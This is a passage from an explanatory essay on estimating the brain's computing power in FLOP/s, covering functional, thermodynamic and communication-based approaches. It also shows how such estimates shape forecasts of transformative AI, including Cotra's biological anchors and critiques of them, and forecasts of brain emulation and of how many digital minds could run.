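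The share of the brain that does the classifier's job is harder to estimate. One possible basis is a set of recordings from 307 neurons in monkey V1, the first visual area of the cortex. The picture on the screen explained more than 15 per cent of the variation in spiking in only about half of these neurons. In that half, it explained 28 per cent on average, and networks trained to classify images accounted for about half of the explainable part. Multiplying ½ × 28 per cent × ½ gives 7 per cent of the variation in V1. If 7 per cent of V1 really did the classifier's job, and doing it took 100 times the classifier's computation, the whole brain would come to between 5 × 10^14 and 5 × 10^15 FLOP/s.

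But the amount of variation a network can predict doesn't measure how much capacity the brain devotes to the network's task. Neurons in a mouse's V1 also respond to the animal's own movements and to where it seems to think it is in a virtual maze. The same cells carry these signals and the visual ones, so there may be no separate part of V1 that classifies images, and no fact about how large that part is. Carlsmith asks, "what fraction of a horse's legs does a wheelbarrow automate?" Both can move loads, but the wheelbarrow doesn't replace any portion of the legs, so it would be odd to answer that the fraction is uncertain but must be at least a millionth.

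People often judge estimates of the brain's computing power by comparing what brains and existing computers can do, and such comparisons have some value. In *Energetics of the Brain and AI* (2016), Sandberg examined the physicist Lawrence Krauss's claim that a computer matching the human mind would draw more than 10 terawatts. At the efficiency of graphics processors of the time, that much power would support about 10^22 FLOP/s. Yet one such processor could already transcribe speech fairly well, and Sandberg found it hard to believe that this was only a hundred-billionth of what a brain does. This is some reason to doubt a figure as high as Krauss's, but it is much less help in deciding whether the brain needs 10^14 or 10^17 FLOP/s.

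The choice of task also matters, because the brain is bad at some very simple ones. A computer can add a thousand numbers in microseconds, while Sandberg reckons a person would take about an hour. The sum needs 999 additions, so a functional estimate based on it would put the brain at about a quarter of an operation per second. Vision is a fairer test, since brains evolved to spot food and predators.

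Estimates based on other abilities are at the low end. The engineer Eric Drexler treated a speech recogniser that used 10^9 FLOP/s as equivalent to at least a thousandth of the brain, which gives at most 10^12 FLOP/s for the whole brain. He also equated a translation system that used 10^11 FLOP/s with a hundredth of the brain, which gives 10^13. Ray Kurzweil used a program for locating sounds and got 10^14. Like the estimate from image classifiers, each figure depends on a guess about what share of the brain the ability uses.

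### Language models as a comparison

Language models now do a much wider range of human work than any of these systems, and the arithmetic behind each word is easy to estimate. A model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Its *parameters* are the numbers that training has adjusted, and many large models use only some of them for any one token. Each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so, as *EvoRouter* (2026) sets out, the main cost of a token is

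**FLOPs per token ≈ 2 × active parameters**

The figures for this calculation come from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a Pro model with 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active for each token, and a smaller Flash model with 13 billion active. The Flash model's successor, described in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), uses 16 billion parameters for each token it writes and 8 billion for each token it reads.

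Converting to FLOP/s requires a speed in tokens per second. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) reports tests in which four AMD accelerators running the older Flash model produced about 89 tokens per second for a single user, or about 4,000 words a minute. The table applies that speed to all three models and also shows 3 tokens per second, which is close to the speed of ordinary speech.

| Model | FLOPs per token written | FLOP/s at 3 tokens per second | FLOP/s at 89 tokens per second |
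|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Pro | 9.8 × 10^10 | 3 × 10^11 | 9 × 10^12 |
| V4-Flash | 2.6 × 10^10 | 8 × 10^10 | 2 × 10^12 |
| V4.1-Flash | 3.2 × 10^10 | 1 × 10^11 | 3 × 10^12 |

The rule leaves out *attention*, the step in which a model compares a new token with earlier ones, so the actual computation per token rises with the length of the text. In V4.1-Flash, going from 4,000 tokens of text to a million adds only about a quarter to the computation for each new token.

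All of these figures are below 10^13 FLOP/s, the bottom of Carlsmith's mechanistic range. DeepSeek reports that V4.1-Flash can handle everyday coding and office work, though it trails the largest models on scientific tasks that call for expert knowledge. One of Carlsmith's examples of what a brain can do was solving a software problem within an hour. V4.1-Flash solves some software problems using a few trillion FLOP/s, so that much computing power is enough for those problems.

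If the model writes 100,000 tokens while solving a problem, it performs about 3 × 10^15 FLOPs over 19 minutes, not counting the computation used to read its input. A brain that worked at 10^15 FLOP/s would perform the same number in three seconds.

None of this measures the brain's computation. The programmer's brain may be doing the same job less efficiently, or it may be doing many other things at the same time, such as seeing the room, keeping the body upright and forming memories. The model's parameters stay fixed while it works, and its figure excludes the far larger computation used to train it. The wheelbarrow problem also applies here, because nobody can scale up from the model to the whole brain without knowing what share of a brain writes software.

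A functional estimate also changes whenever engineers improve the artificial system it is based on. Before the final stages of training, V4.1-Flash matched V4-Pro in knowledge, reasoning and coding with about a third as many active parameters per token written. An estimate for the brain based on V4-Pro would have had to be cut to about a third within months, even if nobody had learned anything new about brains.

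FLOPs are also a poor measure of what these models require from hardware. The counts in *What Does a Token Cost?* (2026), for example, exclude communication and the movement of data in memory. When the four AMD accelerators served 64 requests at once, they produced 1,327 tokens per second, 15 times as many as for one user, so arithmetic cannot have limited the speed of the single reply. *Does Mixture-of-Experts Actually Help Inference on Consumer and Edge Hardware?* (Alfarizy, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared two small models with the same number of active parameters, one of which had many more parameters in total. On a small device with limited memory speed, that model ran about 31 per cent slower and used 2.1 times as much energy per token. A brain keeps its memories in the same synapses that process its signals, so it may not have this overhead in the same form.

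### How much computation 20 watts can buy

Physics limits what any computer can do, whatever its parts, but some of these limits are far too loose to help estimate the computing power a brain requires. In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that a laptop with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre could perform at most 5 × 10^50 operations per second. To reach this limit, the laptop would have to turn its entire mass into energy and use all of it to compute, and Lloyd remarked that its memory would look like a thermonuclear explosion. Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for simulating every molecule in one brain in real time is 10^43 FLOP/s. If each of Lloyd's operations counted as a FLOP, the laptop could simulate 50 million brains at that level of detail.

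A tighter limit comes from the energy it takes to destroy information. Resetting a memory cell to 0 is a *bit erasure*, because afterwards nothing in the cell shows whether it held a 0 or a 1. Two possible states have become one. The second law of thermodynamics does not allow the total number of possible arrangements of a closed system to shrink in this way, so the surroundings must gain at least as many as the cell has lost, and they do so by taking up heat. Rolf Landauer worked out the minimum in 1961. It is kT ln 2 per bit, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature of the surroundings. The brain sheds its heat into blood and skull at about 310 kelvin, so

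**kT ln 2 = 1.38 × 10^−23 × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10^−21 joules per erasure**

**20 joules per second ÷ 3 × 10^−21 joules ≈ 7 × 10^21 erasures per second**

Twenty watts is a generous allowance for the brain's computation, since most estimates of its total power fall between 10 and 20 watts, and perhaps 40 per cent of that goes on upkeep, such as making proteins. Sandberg's published limit of 1.6 × 10^22 is higher only because he took the energy per bit to be 1.3 × 10^−21 joules, less than half the correct value.

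To turn erasures into FLOP/s, one has to know how many bits an operation erases.

| What one operation is | Bits erased | Most operations per second on 20 watts |
|---|---|---|
| Any step that erases a single bit | 1 | 7 × 10^21 |
| Replacing two 8-bit numbers with one 8-bit result | 8 | 9 × 10^20 |
| Multiplying two 8-bit numbers in an efficient digital circuit | 512 | 1 × 10^19 |
| The same, in a circuit whose 3,000 transistors each switch once | 3,000 | 2 × 10^18 |

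The figure of 512 comes from a study of multiplier circuits, which found that the most efficient design erases 8n² bits to multiply two n-bit numbers. Most of those bits are intermediate results. The ceiling therefore falls by a factor of more than 3,000 from the top row to the bottom, although every row assumes the same 20-watt brain and the same law of physics. Carlsmith gives little weight to the lower rows, because an analogue circuit can multiply with far fewer parts and nobody knows whether the brain multiplies like a digital chip.

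The number of bits the brain erases also depends on the level of description. Landauer's principle concerns *logical* states, which are groups of physical states that count as the same for the purpose of a computation. Detailed models are turned into coarse ones by the same kind of grouping. Sandberg cites a study of a simple model network that lost about one bit of information per neuron for every spike. At one spike per second, 10^11 neurons would lose 10^11 bits per second. Erasing them at Landauer's limit would take 3 × 10^−10 watts, about eleven orders of magnitude less than the brain uses. At the level of molecules, the number of erasures would presumably be far higher, up to the ceiling of 7 × 10^21 per second.

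### Why the energy limit is not a proof

This upper limit would hold if the brain computed with ordinary floating-point operations, but the brain may not work that way. Carlsmith extends the bridge analogy to explain why this matters. Suppose every brick needs a pound of mortar, and the old bridge contains at most 100,000 pounds of mortar. If the bridge is made of brick, 100,000 bricks were enough to build it. If it is made of steel, the amount of mortar doesn't limit how many bricks a replacement would need, because steel may need hardly any mortar. Similarly, the brain might carry out steps that erase almost no information yet take many FLOPs to imitate.

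Computation without erasure is possible in principle. Replacing 3 and 4 with their sum erases information, because 2 and 5 also make 7. Keeping the 3 alongside the 7 avoids this, since subtraction recovers the 4. A *reversible* computer uses only steps that can be undone in this way. It can clear leftover numbers by copying out the final answer and then running its steps backwards, which returns its working memory to its starting state. The extra time and circuitry seem to be a modest multiple of the original, though specialists still dispute some of the details. A problem can also be hard without requiring erasure. Factoring RSA-240 took centuries of processor time, but replacing the number with its two prime factors loses no information, because multiplying them gives the number back.

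Carlsmith asked several physicists and computer scientists whether the brain could exploit this loophole. Most of them thought that replicating the brain would take fewer FLOPs than the number of bits it could erase, probably by several orders of magnitude. One reason, given by the physicist Jess Riedel, is that perception consists largely of discarding information. Trillions of photons reach the eye, but a person may only need to learn from them whether to dodge a flying rock to the left or to the right. The physicist Jared Kaplan expected about one erasure per useful operation in most computing systems, because there is seldom much to do with a single bit before discarding it. Christiano was less sure that erasure is the natural way to compute. If evolution had found useful reversible steps early on, brains might have relied on them from the start.

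The arguments about hardware are stronger. A reversible computer saves energy only if its parts waste almost none, which would take devices far more precise than any engineers can make today. A V100 chip uses about a billion times Landauer's minimum for each FLOP. The brain's parts are large, warm and noisy, and many of its signals travel by diffusion, which cannot run backwards without a supply of energy. A typical spike in the cortex uses between 10^10 and 10^11 times kT but carries very few bits. Even one molecule of ATP, the brain's main fuel, releases about 25 kT. The brain uses at most about 2 × 10^20 of these molecules per second, and Christiano was confident that it needs at least ten of them to do the equivalent of one FLOP. That would put the upper limit below 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s.

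This last argument compares the energy that cells use with the work they seem to do, so it relies on a judgement about biology and hardly uses Landauer's principle. Michael Frank, who works on reversible computing, thought some nearly reversible process might contribute to the brain's computation, because too little is known to exclude it. Carlsmith sided with the majority and put the chance that matching the brain takes more than 10^21 FLOP/s at less than 10 per cent. Even if that is right, the limit rules out only the most detailed models of neurons and none of his mechanistic range.

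### Estimates from communication

A few researchers have based their estimates on how much information the brain moves around. The research group AI Impacts used a benchmark that measures how quickly a computer can follow links through a large random network. It treated each spike that arrives at a synapse as one link followed, which gave the brain between 2 × 10^13 and 6 × 10^14 links per second. The supercomputers in its small sample performed 500 to 600 FLOP/s for every link they could follow per second. If the same ratio held for brains, the estimate for the brain would be 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Because the method counts spikes at synapses, it depends on the level of description no less than a mechanistic estimate does.

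Christiano compared the brain with a V100 GPU. He roughly estimated that neurons send about 10^11 bytes per second to others nearby and 10^9 across the whole brain. The V100 moves 10^12 bytes per second to and from its memory and 3 × 10^11 to other chips, so the brain communicates less than the chip. If evolution and engineering led to a similar balance between moving information and processing it, the brain probably also computes no more than the chip's 10^14 FLOP/s.

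Comparing memory instead of communication gives the opposite result. At one byte per synapse, the brain stores 10^14 to 10^15 bytes, enough to fill the memory of 3,000 to 30,000 V100s. Together, those chips perform 3 × 10^17 to 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s.

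## What the choice of level does to forecasts of AI

The simplest way to forecast AI from the brain is to estimate when computers will match the brain's computing power. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Hans Moravec expected supercomputers to reach 10^13 operations per second, the lower of his figures for the brain, by about 2010. He predicted that human-level AI would arrive at about the same time. Human-level AI had not arrived by 2010, although supercomputers had reached that speed.

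When computing power grows exponentially, a more detailed level of description can greatly raise the estimate of the power needed to match the brain while delaying the forecast date by only a few years. Ray Kurzweil predicted in 2001 that a $1,000 computer would match the brain in 2023, at 2 × 10^16 operations per second, and would be ten billion times as powerful as a brain by 2049. That implies tenfold growth every 2.6 years. His 2005 estimate of 10^19, which allowed for processing in dendrites, is 500 times as high, but at the same rate of growth it would delay the date by only seven years, to 2030.

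Both men compared hardware with the computing power needed to *run* a system like the brain. But someone also has to find the right program. AI developers do this mainly by training, in which a network processes a huge number of examples while an algorithm adjusts its parameters. Training can take far more computation than running the finished network.

### Cotra's chain from the brain to a training run

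Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a draft report for Open Philanthropy, included the computation needed for training. TAI is transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra asked when a developer could afford to train a single model capable of this, and estimated the computation in five steps:

1. The brain performs about 10^15 FLOP/s. Carlsmith, in a summary for Open Philanthropy, thought it more likely than not that this is enough to match the brain's performance.
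2. A transformative model needs about ten times as much, because the designs of 2020 were probably less efficient than evolution's. That makes 10^16 FLOPs per *subjective second*, the time in which the model processes as much information as a person does in one second.
3. Typical networks use each parameter for 1 to 100 FLOPs per input, and Cotra assumed 0.1 to 10 inputs per second. She settled on about 30 FLOPs per parameter per second, which gives 3 × 10^14 parameters.
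4. The number of training examples grows with the number of parameters, raised to a power of about 0.8.
5. Each example lasts for an *effective horizon*, the subjective time a model must run before anyone can tell whether a change to it was an improvement.

The computation needed for training is then

**training FLOPs = F × H × K × P^0.8**

Here F is the number of FLOPs per subjective second, H is the horizon in subjective seconds and P is the number of parameters. The number of examples is K × P^0.8, where K is a constant estimated from existing networks. With a horizon of 32 seconds, Cotra's median is about 10^31 FLOPs, which implies roughly 3 × 10^13 examples. The same amount of computation would run the finished model at human speed for about 30 million years.

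Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. A model that answers customers' calls can get useful feedback within minutes, while one that must learn a new profession might need months or years of experience before anyone can judge how well it learns. She therefore used short, medium and long horizons, with medians of about 32 seconds, nine hours and one year. She also considered three other anchors, each based on a different biological quantity. The last column of the table shows how much the training computation grows if the brain figure is ten times higher.

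| Anchor | What sets the amount of computation | Median FLOPs | Weight | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain from birth to age 32, with an allowance for less efficient learning | 10^28 | 5% | 10 times |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, 32-second examples | 10^31 | 20% | 60 times |
| Genome | One parameter per byte of the human genome, examples lasting years | 3 × 10^33 | 10% | 10 times |
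| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, nine-hour examples | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 60 times |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, one-year examples | 10^38 | 15% | 60 times |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% | 10 times |

Cotra kept the remaining 10 per cent for the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low.

The level of abstraction affects the first step. For the three horizon anchors, it affects the total in two ways, because a larger model needs more computation for each second of training and also has more parameters, so it needs more examples. A tenfold increase in the estimate of the brain's computation multiplies the total by 10 × 10^0.8, or about 60, which Cotra rounds to a hundred. In the genome anchor, the number of parameters stays fixed at 7.5 × 10^8, so only the computation per second rises.

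Even the evolution anchor depends on the level of abstraction. Cotra assumed that, over 10^16 seconds, about 10^21 animals were alive at any time, each with a nervous system like a nematode's that performed 10^4 FLOP/s. That rate is close to one operation per second for each of the worm's 7,500 or so synapses. At Sandberg and Bostrom's electrophysiological level, each synapse would need about 10^7 FLOP/s, and the evolution anchor would rise from 10^41 to nearly 10^48 FLOPs.

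Cotra projected three trends to get dates. According to a summary by Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, the projections have the price of computation halving every 2.5 years until it has fallen a millionfold, better algorithms halving the computation needed every two to three years, and spending on the largest training run doubling every two years after 2025, up to 1 per cent of the largest economy's output. The result was a 10 per cent chance that transformative AI would be affordable by 2031 and a 50 per cent chance by 2052.

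### From orders of magnitude to years

The delay caused by an error in the brain figure depends on which trend the forecaster uses. Suppose the required computation is a thousand times higher than expected, which is about ten doublings. If developers rely only on falling prices, which halve every 2.5 years, the error delays them by 25 years. But developers have also been spending more. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 look back at Cotra's forecast, gives Epoch AI's estimate that the computation available for training grows 3.6 times a year. At that rate, a thousandfold increase takes 5.4 years. Better algorithms also make each FLOP about three times as useful every year, which raises combined growth to 10.7 times a year and shortens the delay to less than three years.

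The table applies these rates to different brain figures, starting from Cotra's medium-horizon anchor. It assumes that a tenfold change in the brain figure changes training computation by a factor of 10^1.8.

| Brain figure (FLOP/s) | Where it comes from | Change in training computation | Shift at 3.6 times a year | Shift at 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | Bottom of Carlsmith's mechanistic range | 4,000 times less | 6 years earlier | 3 years earlier |
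| 10^15 | Cotra's central figure | none | none | none |
| 10^17 | Top of Carlsmith's mechanistic range | 4,000 times more | 6 years later | 3 years later |
| 10^19 | Spiking network updated every millisecond | 10^7 times more | 13 years later | 7 years later |
| 10^22 | Electrophysiology | 4 × 10^12 times more | 23 years later | 12 years later |
| 10^25 | Metabolites | 10^18 times more | 32 years later | 17 years later |

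Going from one end of Carlsmith's range to the other therefore moves the date by about seven years at the faster rate. The delays in the bottom two rows are almost certainly too short, because no trend of this kind can continue for that long. Under Cotra's limits on prices and spending, a training run 10^18 times larger might never become affordable.

The AI model in Cotra's forecast only has to do useful work, so someone forecasting AI has less reason to use those rows than someone who wants to emulate a brain.

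### A forecast of less than 1 per cent

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, used a much higher estimate for the brain. They defined transformative artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They listed ten things that would have to happen by 2043, estimated the probability of each assuming the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied the results to get 0.4 per cent.

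Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a 16 per cent chance that running AI would cost less than $25 an hour for each human worker it could replace, the lowest probability of any item in their forecast. They estimated that the brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s, and gave an 80 per cent chance that AGI would need computing power within four orders of magnitude of that. They also estimated that existing hardware was about five orders of magnitude less cost-efficient than the brain, and expected it to improve by at most two orders of magnitude within 15 years. If the brain performs only 10^15 FLOP/s, most or all of that gap disappears, and 2023 hardware was already roughly as cost-efficient as a brain.

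The brain figure also affects their 46 per cent chance that industry could make enough chips and electricity, since they thought AGI might need between 100,000 and a billion silicon wafers. Setting both probabilities to 100 per cent raises the final answer from 0.4 to 5.4 per cent, so the high brain figure can lower the answer by a factor of up to about 14. The other eight steps, which include inventing the algorithms, building good robots and avoiding wars, keep the estimate low whatever level of description is right.

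Language models have since done some software work using less than 10^13 FLOP/s, which is more than seven orders of magnitude below Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's figure for the brain and well outside their 80 per cent range. This is evidence that much valuable work needs far less computing power than they expected, though it doesn't refute a forecast about nearly all human work.

### Yudkowsky's objection

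Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued in 2021 that forecasters should discard the brain figure. He said that how much computation AI needs depends on what its designers know, and that biology supplies a single data point, produced by evolution with methods quite unlike an engineer's. He compared using the brain figure to forecasting from energy use. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. People can see that this prediction is absurd because they know something about how brains and chips use energy. Yudkowsky thought the computing comparison looks better than it is because people know much less about how each would use computation.

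He also expected estimates based on today's methods to be too high. Designers' knowledge grows and is rarely lost, so the computation needed to build AI keeps falling. He doubted that assuming a steady rate of algorithmic progress would correct for this. If algorithms had become only about 50 times more efficient since 2006, researchers with 2006 methods and 50 times the computation should have been able to match the AI of 2021, which he found implausible.

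Yudkowsky was confident that a machine could match human intelligence with fewer operations than the brain uses. A neuron can fire at most a few hundred times a second, so the brain has to spread its work over billions of slow parts. A fast processor can do a thousand parallel steps one after another, but a thousand slow processors cannot always match its speed on a long sequence of steps that each depend on the one before. This argument shows that some tasks need fewer operations on a chip, but not how many fewer, so it cannot supply a better estimate than the brain's operation count.

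Cotra had allowed for new methods. Training one huge network might work without any further insight, so by the time developers can afford to do it, somebody may well have used either that method or a cheaper one. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy developed this defence in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still valued the method for giving a rough upper limit on how long transformative AI might take.

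Yudkowsky replied that a limit of this kind holds only if the route that uses more computing power would work. He suspected that a GPT-type network, scaled up to the size of a brain, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020. Karnofsky thought something fairly close to that design was a strong contender, especially with decades to improve it.

If the brain figure serves as an upper limit, too coarse a level of description is a more serious error than too fine a one. The network may be too small to do the job at a coarse level, so the limit may be false, whereas too fine a level gives a limit that is valid but too late to be useful. A forecaster who wants a safe limit therefore has a reason to choose a finer level than one who wants the most likely date.

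### The forecast seen from 2026

Over the past six years, most of the gains in AI have come from larger training runs and steadily better algorithms, as Cotra and Karnofsky expected, without the new paradigm that Yudkowsky expected. But progress so far favours Yudkowsky's view of how soon AGI would arrive. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that typical forecasts for AGI now range from the late 2020s to the 2040s, so Cotra's median of 2052 looks too late. The essay attributes most of the error to Cotra's assumption that algorithms improve by about 30 per cent a year. Epoch AI's estimate is 200 per cent.

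Cotra's main evidence was a study of image classifiers, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 network had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for an entire transformative system, because it seemed harder to improve than a classifier with a single clear score. Later research found that progress at the frontier is much faster than on easy tasks such as this one. Cotra had said that she spent the least time on this part of her model. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* notes that she spent most of her time on the computation required, for which her estimates span more than 20 orders of magnitude.

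By a rough calculation, underestimating the growth rate was about as serious an error as choosing a brain figure a thousand times too high. GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOPs to train, and Cotra's medium-horizon median is 3 × 10^34. Closing that gap takes 21 years if compute grows 3.6 times a year, roughly the combined rate Cotra expected, according to the essay. It takes 11 years at 10.7 times a year. To get the earlier date at the slower rate, Cotra would have needed a brain figure nearly a thousand times lower.

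Using other people's growth rates also changes the forecast from Cotra's model. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reran the model with inputs from experienced forecasters in a tournament and got about a 35 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2070. When asked directly, the median forecaster in the group gave 3.75 per cent, so most of them evidently did not base their view on a model like Cotra's.

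At a growth rate of 10.7 times a year, the largest training runs of 2026 would be equivalent to about 10^29 FLOPs with 2020 algorithms. That is above Cotra's lifetime anchor and about a seventieth of her short-horizon median. AI systems now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concludes that the short-horizon anchor is ruled out because AI can already do tasks lasting seconds without being transformative. But Cotra's horizon describes the experience needed for each training example, not the length of the tasks a trained model can do. She thought skills learned from short examples might carry over to longer tasks. The anchor's median is also still a year or two away at the current rate of growth.

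Forecasters now have direct measurements of AI capabilities that didn't exist in 2020. The evaluation group METR measures the length of the tasks AI can complete, counted in the time a person would need, and forecasters can extend the trend in that length without estimating the brain's computing power. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, guessed that AI would start to speed up its own development substantially once it could handle tasks lasting between a few weeks and a few months. But a trend measured on test tasks may not hold for the rest of a researcher's work.

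### Where forecasters still need a brain figure

Nobody can forecast brain emulation from the progress of language models, because an emulation has to reproduce a brain's inner dynamics at some level. In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) treated the required level as unknown. His program generated 100,000 possible futures, drawing at random for each one a level, a budget between a million and a billion dollars, a curve for the future price of computation, and dates for success in scanning a brain and in turning the scan into a working model. Emulation arrived once the budget could buy enough computation for that level and both the scanning and the modelling had succeeded.

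The median date was 2064, and half of the successful scenarios fell between 2053 and 2080. Sandberg drew the level from a distribution centred on detailed electrophysiology, with a spread of one level. About two-thirds of the draws therefore fall between a spiking network and metabolites, or from 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s. The budget varies by only three orders of magnitude, so the level accounts for most of the variation in how cheap computation has to become.

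Sandberg did not report how much of the spread in dates comes from the choice of level, but other factors probably account for much of it. Hardware was the last requirement to arrive in only 56 per cent of scenarios. In most of the others, neuroscientists still had to make sense of the scan, so a slightly finer level would often not have changed the date. An emulation could arrive early because the brain could be emulated in little detail, but also because the project was well funded or chips improved quickly.

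The assumed growth of computing power had a larger effect on the median. Sandberg's main version fitted an S-shaped curve to past data, which allowed for a recent speed-up and an eventual levelling-off. An exponential fitted to the same data grew more slowly and moved the median to 2115. Hardware was then nearly always the last requirement to be met, so the choice of level probably accounted for more of the 28 years between the quartiles. Data from another source gave a median of 2059, but computers never became powerful enough in 51 per cent of scenarios, compared with 20 per cent in the main version.

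The level also affects what happens once emulation works. If a coarse model is enough but neuroscientists take decades to find it, a million dollars may by then buy enough computing power to run billions of emulations. If a very detailed model is needed, a single emulation might use more electricity than the world now produces. Sandberg counted only processing power, although memory now limits the largest simulations of simple neurons more than processing does.

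Estimates of the brain's computing power can also be used to estimate how many digital minds a given amount of hardware could run. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) notes that earlier attempts to estimate the number of digital minds counted basic operations. This method requires choosing how many operations per second make one mind. If the world devoted 10^22 FLOP/s to digital minds, that would be enough for ten million minds at 10^15 FLOP/s each, but only one at the electrophysiological level, which requires 10^22 FLOP/s.

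Shiller based his forecast mainly on demand. He defined digital minds by observable traits such as stable goals, a consistent personality and the ability to learn, and estimated how many AI companions, assistants and workers people would want. He then checked this estimate against projections of the supply of AI chips, which still required an assumption about how much computing power each mind uses. He concluded that there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, and he expected demand to limit their number more than computing power would. That conclusion depends on these minds needing about as much computation as AI systems do, and it would not hold for emulations that had to include every neuron's ion channels.
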